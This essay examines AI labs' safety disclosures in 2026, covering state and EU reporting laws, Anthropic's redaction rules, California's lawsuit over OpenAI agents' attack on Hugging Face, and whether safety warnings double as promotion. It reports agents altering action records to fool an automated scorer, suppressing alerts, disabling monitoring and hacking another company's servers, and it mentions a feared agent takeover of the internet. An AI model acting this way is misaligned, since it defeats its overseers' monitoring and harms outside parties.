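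However, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a lab can leave out a model's everyday faults. The law also doesn't require a public report until people outside the lab, other than testers, can use the model. A lab can therefore announce what an internal model has achieved without publishing anything about its safety. Large developers do send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these stay confidential.

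Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from stolen models or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it greatly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

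Anthropic's incidents probably don't qualify, since nobody was hurt and the models weren't trying to fool the company. OpenAI's might, because Forlini reports that the agents altered records of their actions so that an automated scorer would accept their answers. A lawyer could argue either that this was deception to defeat monitoring or that it was cheating on a test with no link to any catastrophe. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one. CalMatters (2025) explains that officials may share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary.

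A developer may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the type of redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

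The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The fine alone would do little to deter a lab that valued a smooth launch, though a public case would also damage its reputation.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it differs from California's law mainly in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce New York's law, so members of the public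 who suspect a lab of hiding something can't sue under it. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

In the European Union, duties for the makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Most large labs follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter must do the following:

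- Send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if they send an interim version first.
- Report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 days for major disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.
- Publish a summary of the safety report where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, leaving out sensitive commercial information.

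The EU's system therefore requires more disclosure to regulators than California's does, but guarantees less to the public. Its deadlines might have applied to the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The OpenAI agents started in a laboratory exercise and ended on another company's servers, so there are arguments both for and against applying the exemption. EU fines can be much larger than California's, reaching 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter is about $2 billion.

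Congress may replace the American state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft that would override them, require AI companies to take reasonable care, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

### Anthropic's redaction rules

Labs also set their own disclosure rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, promises a risk report every three to six months, separate from the system cards. Its reasons for redacting the public version "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, so the list is open-ended, unlike California's. Intellectual property also covers "other confidential business information", which could describe almost anything a company would rather not publish.

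Anthropic limits its freedom to redact in several ways. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full report, and most staff see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But many of these employees own shares, so they aren't neutral judges of whether a missing passage would matter to outsiders.

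Neither the outside organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and a trust whose trustees have no such interest must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewers see almost everything and assess whether the redactions are reasonable. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost. This is a stronger arrangement than METR's October 2026 review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

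But Anthropic has to hold such a review on its own initiative only if the report covers a model that can replace the company's researchers or has dramatically sped up AI progress, and the redactions leave out something important for judging the risk. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether the redactions meet that condition. The condition about the model may be met soon, since Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration.

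Anthropic's policy remains voluntary. The company has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, and it handles California's requirements in separate documents. Breaking a promise about redactions may therefore not violate California law, although investors could sue if the company had misled them about it.

### Other reasons to say little

Security concerns explain some omissions better than others. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its incidents to protect the organisations involved, and the transcripts could well have shown attackers those organisations' weaknesses. Security is a weaker explanation for the lack of code in OpenAI's report, because Hugging Face had published code a month earlier. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not have thought the agents' instructions important enough to include. OpenAI did not respond when asked.

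Safety teams are also very busy. Anthropic launched 11 models between 1 January and 13 October, about one every 26 days. By the spring it was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks. But a lab's workload is partly its own choice. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which shows that a lab can find staff for urgent work if it accepts slower product development. So when a lab blames a late report on a lack of time, commercial pressure may be part of the reason it lacked time.

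On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants the company to give up profits from risky practices (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI, which had reported in October that its internal agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published. Whatever the merits of the case, a lab's lawyers can now argue that a candid safety report may be used as evidence in court.

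AI labs also have a financial interest in protecting trade secrets. A useful safety finding often reveals how a lab trains its models, so labs could withhold such findings to keep them from rivals, as the drug companies Kao studied apparently did with trial results. They could do this even if the findings wouldn't worry investors.

### What would show a financial motive

The clearest evidence would be an internal record showing that someone held back or toned down a finished safety finding because of a launch, a funding round or a share sale. Outsiders are more likely to see such records than they were a year ago, because California requires labs to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents and lawsuits can force companies to hand over emails. The Florida Attorney General's Office is already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that they put speed and commercial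 gain ahead of users' safety and played down the risks of ChatGPT. The allegations are unproven, but the company may have to produce documents that bear on motive.

Researchers could also check whether labs' corrections to their first accounts of incidents usually make matters look worse, which could suggest that the first accounts were softened. But even an honest lab's corrections would lean towards bad news, because investigators who keep looking usually find more problems. Five corrections in a row towards worse news would therefore be more likely than the roughly one in 32 expected if either direction were equally likely. A fair test would compare the labs' corrections with those of organisations that investigate similar incidents but have no investors, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

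Anthropic's share sale allows another comparison. Researchers could measure how much its system cards reveal before and after November 2026, and compare the change with OpenAI's over the same period. Because a lab can fill a long card with reassuring results, they would need specific measures, such as the number of unfavourable results and whether an outsider published them first. Even then, a listed company's lawyers might make its language more cautious without considering the share price, and researchers would need internal messages to tell whether legal caution or the share price caused the change.

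## Are warnings of danger a form of promotion?

A lab that worries about its reputation has reasons to play down the dangers of its models. Critics also accuse labs of exaggerating those dangers, because a warning that a model is dangerously powerful also promotes its abilities.

### The charge

Quartz wrote that a January 2026 essay on AI's risks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "also reads as a positioning statement". In June, Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes two sceptical academics. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, said the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, said of Anthropic's proposal, "I don't think it's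 a genuine call to slow down". Tom's Hardware raised the possibility of "bluster", and Scherer mentioned, without taking a side, the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are "a stealth marketing campaign".

A warning could benefit a lab in several ways. A bank that reads that a model can find flaws in almost any software may want to use the model, if only to check its own systems. A warning can also lead to rules that favor the lab. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give the company an advantage over rivals.

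Amodei (2026) describes a third benefit, recruitment, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wants rivals to copy the practice, in what he calls a "race to the top". If his account is right, a reputation for caution is also worth money to Anthropic.

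Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is real but comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

### The defence

Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he helped found Anthropic, so he didn't invent the concern to sell Claude. His early concern doesn't explain why he publishes a particular warning when he does. Many of his employees share the worry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system able to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many signers presumably own shares that could lose value under strict limits.

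Warnings can also cause trouble for the company that issues them. New York's comptroller cited Anthropic's own words when asking it to pause its share sale. On 12 June, eight days after the paper on self-improvement, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the department cited undefined national security concerns. Anthropic then suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). The order's timing doesn't show that the paper caused it, but a company that repeatedly tells officials its products are dangerous can expect some of them to act.

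Amodei says that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. If he is right, those sacrifices are better evidence of his sincerity than anything he has written.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. A costly signal is an action that someone would be unlikely to take unless what it implied was true. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education as his example. If studying is harder for less able people, employers can learn something about ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful.

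Suppose that two labs can take the same public step. One is worried about AI and the other only wants attention. Either lab would gain b from the publicity and lose c in sales, time or legal risk. The worried lab also puts a value v on making AI safer. The attention-seeking lab takes the step if b is greater than c, and the worried lab takes it if b + v is greater than c. The step therefore tells the two apart only when

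b < c < b + v

A blog post costs so little that both labs would publish it. Even the worried lab would not take a step that costs more than b + v.

Real labs are less predictable, so a reader has to think in probabilities. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that a lab is worried, and thinks that 90% of worried labs and 60% of attention-seeking ones would publish a warning. After reading one, the reader should raise the 50% to 60%. If 30% of worried labs and only 5% of the others would delay a profitable launch, seeing a delay should raise it much further:

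(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 86%

If the lab does not delay, the probability falls only to 42%, because most worried labs wouldn't have delayed either. Karpf's point about the listing is therefore evidence against Amodei, but its strength depends on how often a sincerely worried executive would postpone a share sale.

Competition gives even a very worried lab a reason not to act. If rivals carry on, a lab that slows down loses its lead and barely reduces the danger, so v is close to zero. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is reasonable, but any lab could use it to justify never acting. A promise to slow down if everyone else does commits a lab to nothing until the others agree.

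### June 2026

Anthropic published its paper on 4 June, three days after announcing that it had filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industrywide pause, which is stronger than the paper's wording. On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Neither statement committed its company to slowing down.

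Much of the evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* could have come from an advertisement for Claude:

- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026.
- On the most open-ended programming tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, the code ran about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

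Any argument that AI is close to building its own successors has to include figures like these, so including them doesn't show a wish to advertise. Anthropic also qualified several of its claims, which a marketing department probably wouldn't have done. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it said that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It also thought that its researchers had overestimated how much the model helped them, and it admitted that one of its safety research results hadn't transferred cleanly to full-scale models.

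Both labs carried on with their commercial plans. Stan notes that in the same fortnight they also offered free developer tools to attract users. The warnings may have carried a little legal risk, since forecasts can cause problems for a company in its quiet period. But quiet-period rules exist because publicity can help to sell shares, so the risk is little evidence that the warnings went against the companies' interests.

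The June papers are consistent with sincere worry, but by the test above they are mostly weak evidence of it, because a lab that only wanted attention could have published them too.

### September 2026

The second round of warnings included more criticism from inside the labs. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that the methods for aligning and monitoring models were not yet good enough for labs to go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Mink notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that OpenAI had made confident claims about Astra's alignment at the launch. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of acting irresponsibly. Quitting a highly paid job weeks before the employer lists its shares is much stronger evidence of sincerity than writing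 an essay, but it tells us more about Coxon's beliefs than about his employers'.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under his three-step plan, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

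Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, backed the proposal too. OpenAI later said it would support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) gives the figures for Asia and Europe, and *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) gives those for the United States.

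| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI (Japan) | −10% |
| SK Hynix, memory chips (South Korea) | More than −6% |
| Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | More than −4% |
| Infineon, chips (Germany) | More than −7% in early trading |
| ASML, chipmaking equipment (Netherlands) | More than −5% in early trading |
| AMD | −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% |
| Nasdaq index fund | −0.5% |

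The broad US market barely moved, so a general sell-off explains little of this. If Nvidia usually moves one and a half times as far as the Nasdaq fund, about 2.5 points of its fall are unexplained by the fund's move. A drop of that size would not be unusual for such a volatile share, but chance is a less likely explanation for chip companies on three continents falling together.

It is harder to say which news caused the fall. OpenAI's listing plans also changed publicly that weekend. Altman told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety, and ruled out 2026. That could explain why SoftBank fell furthest, since a listing would have made its OpenAI stake easier to sell. Traders were also dealing with the war involving Iran, and President Trump rejected calls for AI regulation, which made binding limits less likely.

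The fall in share prices counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the warnings are promotion, because investors who heard them as boasts would have had no reason to sell. But the companies whose shares fell mostly supply the labs or invest in them. A joint slowdown could even help the labs, because each would spend less on the race to train better models while its rivals did the same. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back usually raise concerns under competition law, because customers may end up paying more.

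The delay to OpenAI's IPO is probably weak evidence that Altman was acting on his safety concerns, because OpenAI gave up little by waiting. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) notes that the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had tumbled after their debut. OpenAI would also have had to describe a fresh safety scandal in its prospectus. It kept selling in the meantime. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks on 10 September, the day before the interview. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but he had enough ordinary reasons to delay anyway.

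Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion. In September it had been discussing around $2 trillion, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Its warnings might have contributed to the difference, but the September talks were preliminary and investors had cooled on AI companies generally.

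The analyst Gil Luria thought investors need not take the warnings badly. In his view, a real slowdown would mean no listing, no more computing power and no more model training, and "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic had agreed to buy $517 billion of computing in the 11 months to August, though much of it will go to serving customers. Luria's standard was also stricter than the one Amodei had proposed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

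Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals is the best candidate for a costly signal in this episode, because they could have found something embarrassing in the weeks before the share sale. By November it had begun working with them. Karpf doubts that the arrangement will remain independent. He argues that bank supervisors have power only because governments require them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would work beside much better-paid employees and might hope to join them. He compares this with the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. If Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, it has risked less than it seems to, and the commitment will be stronger evidence of its sincerity if it survives an unflattering report.

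### Models that labs held back

A lab that withholds a model can lose sales, which usually doesn't happen when it publishes an essay warning of danger. But withholding a model can also attract a great deal of attention.

| Model | What the lab gave up | Attention it gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Almost nothing, since it had no commercial product | Worldwide press coverage |
| The first Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Possibly an early lead in chatbots | None at the time |
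| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Sales to the general public | Very large |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Sales during the delay, while Anthropic released a rival model | Some, through reports of the delay |

The first Claude is the most persuasive of these cases. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the lead in consumer AI. Because the public didn't know Claude existed, Anthropic gained no publicity by holding it back. However, Anthropic gave this explanation itself, after ChatGPT had succeeded, and the young company may also not have been ready to serve millions of users.

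Mythos Preview is harder to judge. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly, and the announcement made Mythos famous. Withholding it probably cost Anthropic less than it seems, because a lab with a limited number of chips can use them to sell something else. If a chip would earn $14 an hour serving Mythos and $10 an hour serving an older model, withholding Mythos costs $4 an hour, not $14. Keeping a model private also makes it harder for rivals to train on its answers. So a lab that cared only about money might have made the same choice, especially if it expected the publicity to help sell its other models.

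But the reason Anthropic gave was a good one. It reported that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, faster than people could fix them. Criminals with the same model could have found many of the same flaws.

### Do warnings sell?

If warnings put customers off, the effect has been too small to stop Anthropic growing. According to Randall, its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, a period in which it published several prominent warnings. Its models also improved greatly, which is a more obvious reason for customers to buy them than the warnings. The strong demand for its shares in November doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors either.

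Sales figures can't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the capability it describes. An experiment could do this by showing some buyers only a model's test scores and others the same scores with a safety warning. If the second group offered more money, that would directly support the claim that warnings act as promotion.

### Motive and truth

A lab's executives can be frightened of AI and also pleased that saying so makes their company look important. The June and September episodes are consistent with both feelings and don't show which matters more. Even if promotion were the only motive, the warning could still be right.

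Giansiracusa also criticised the warning on its merits, which is more useful. He argued that AI writing more code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". Outsiders can test that claim by measuring how much of a lab's research AI can do without help. In September, Amodei said he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. By September 2027, researchers should be able to test whether models have that ability. If no attack has happened by then, that wouldn't show he was wrong, since better safeguards could have prevented one.
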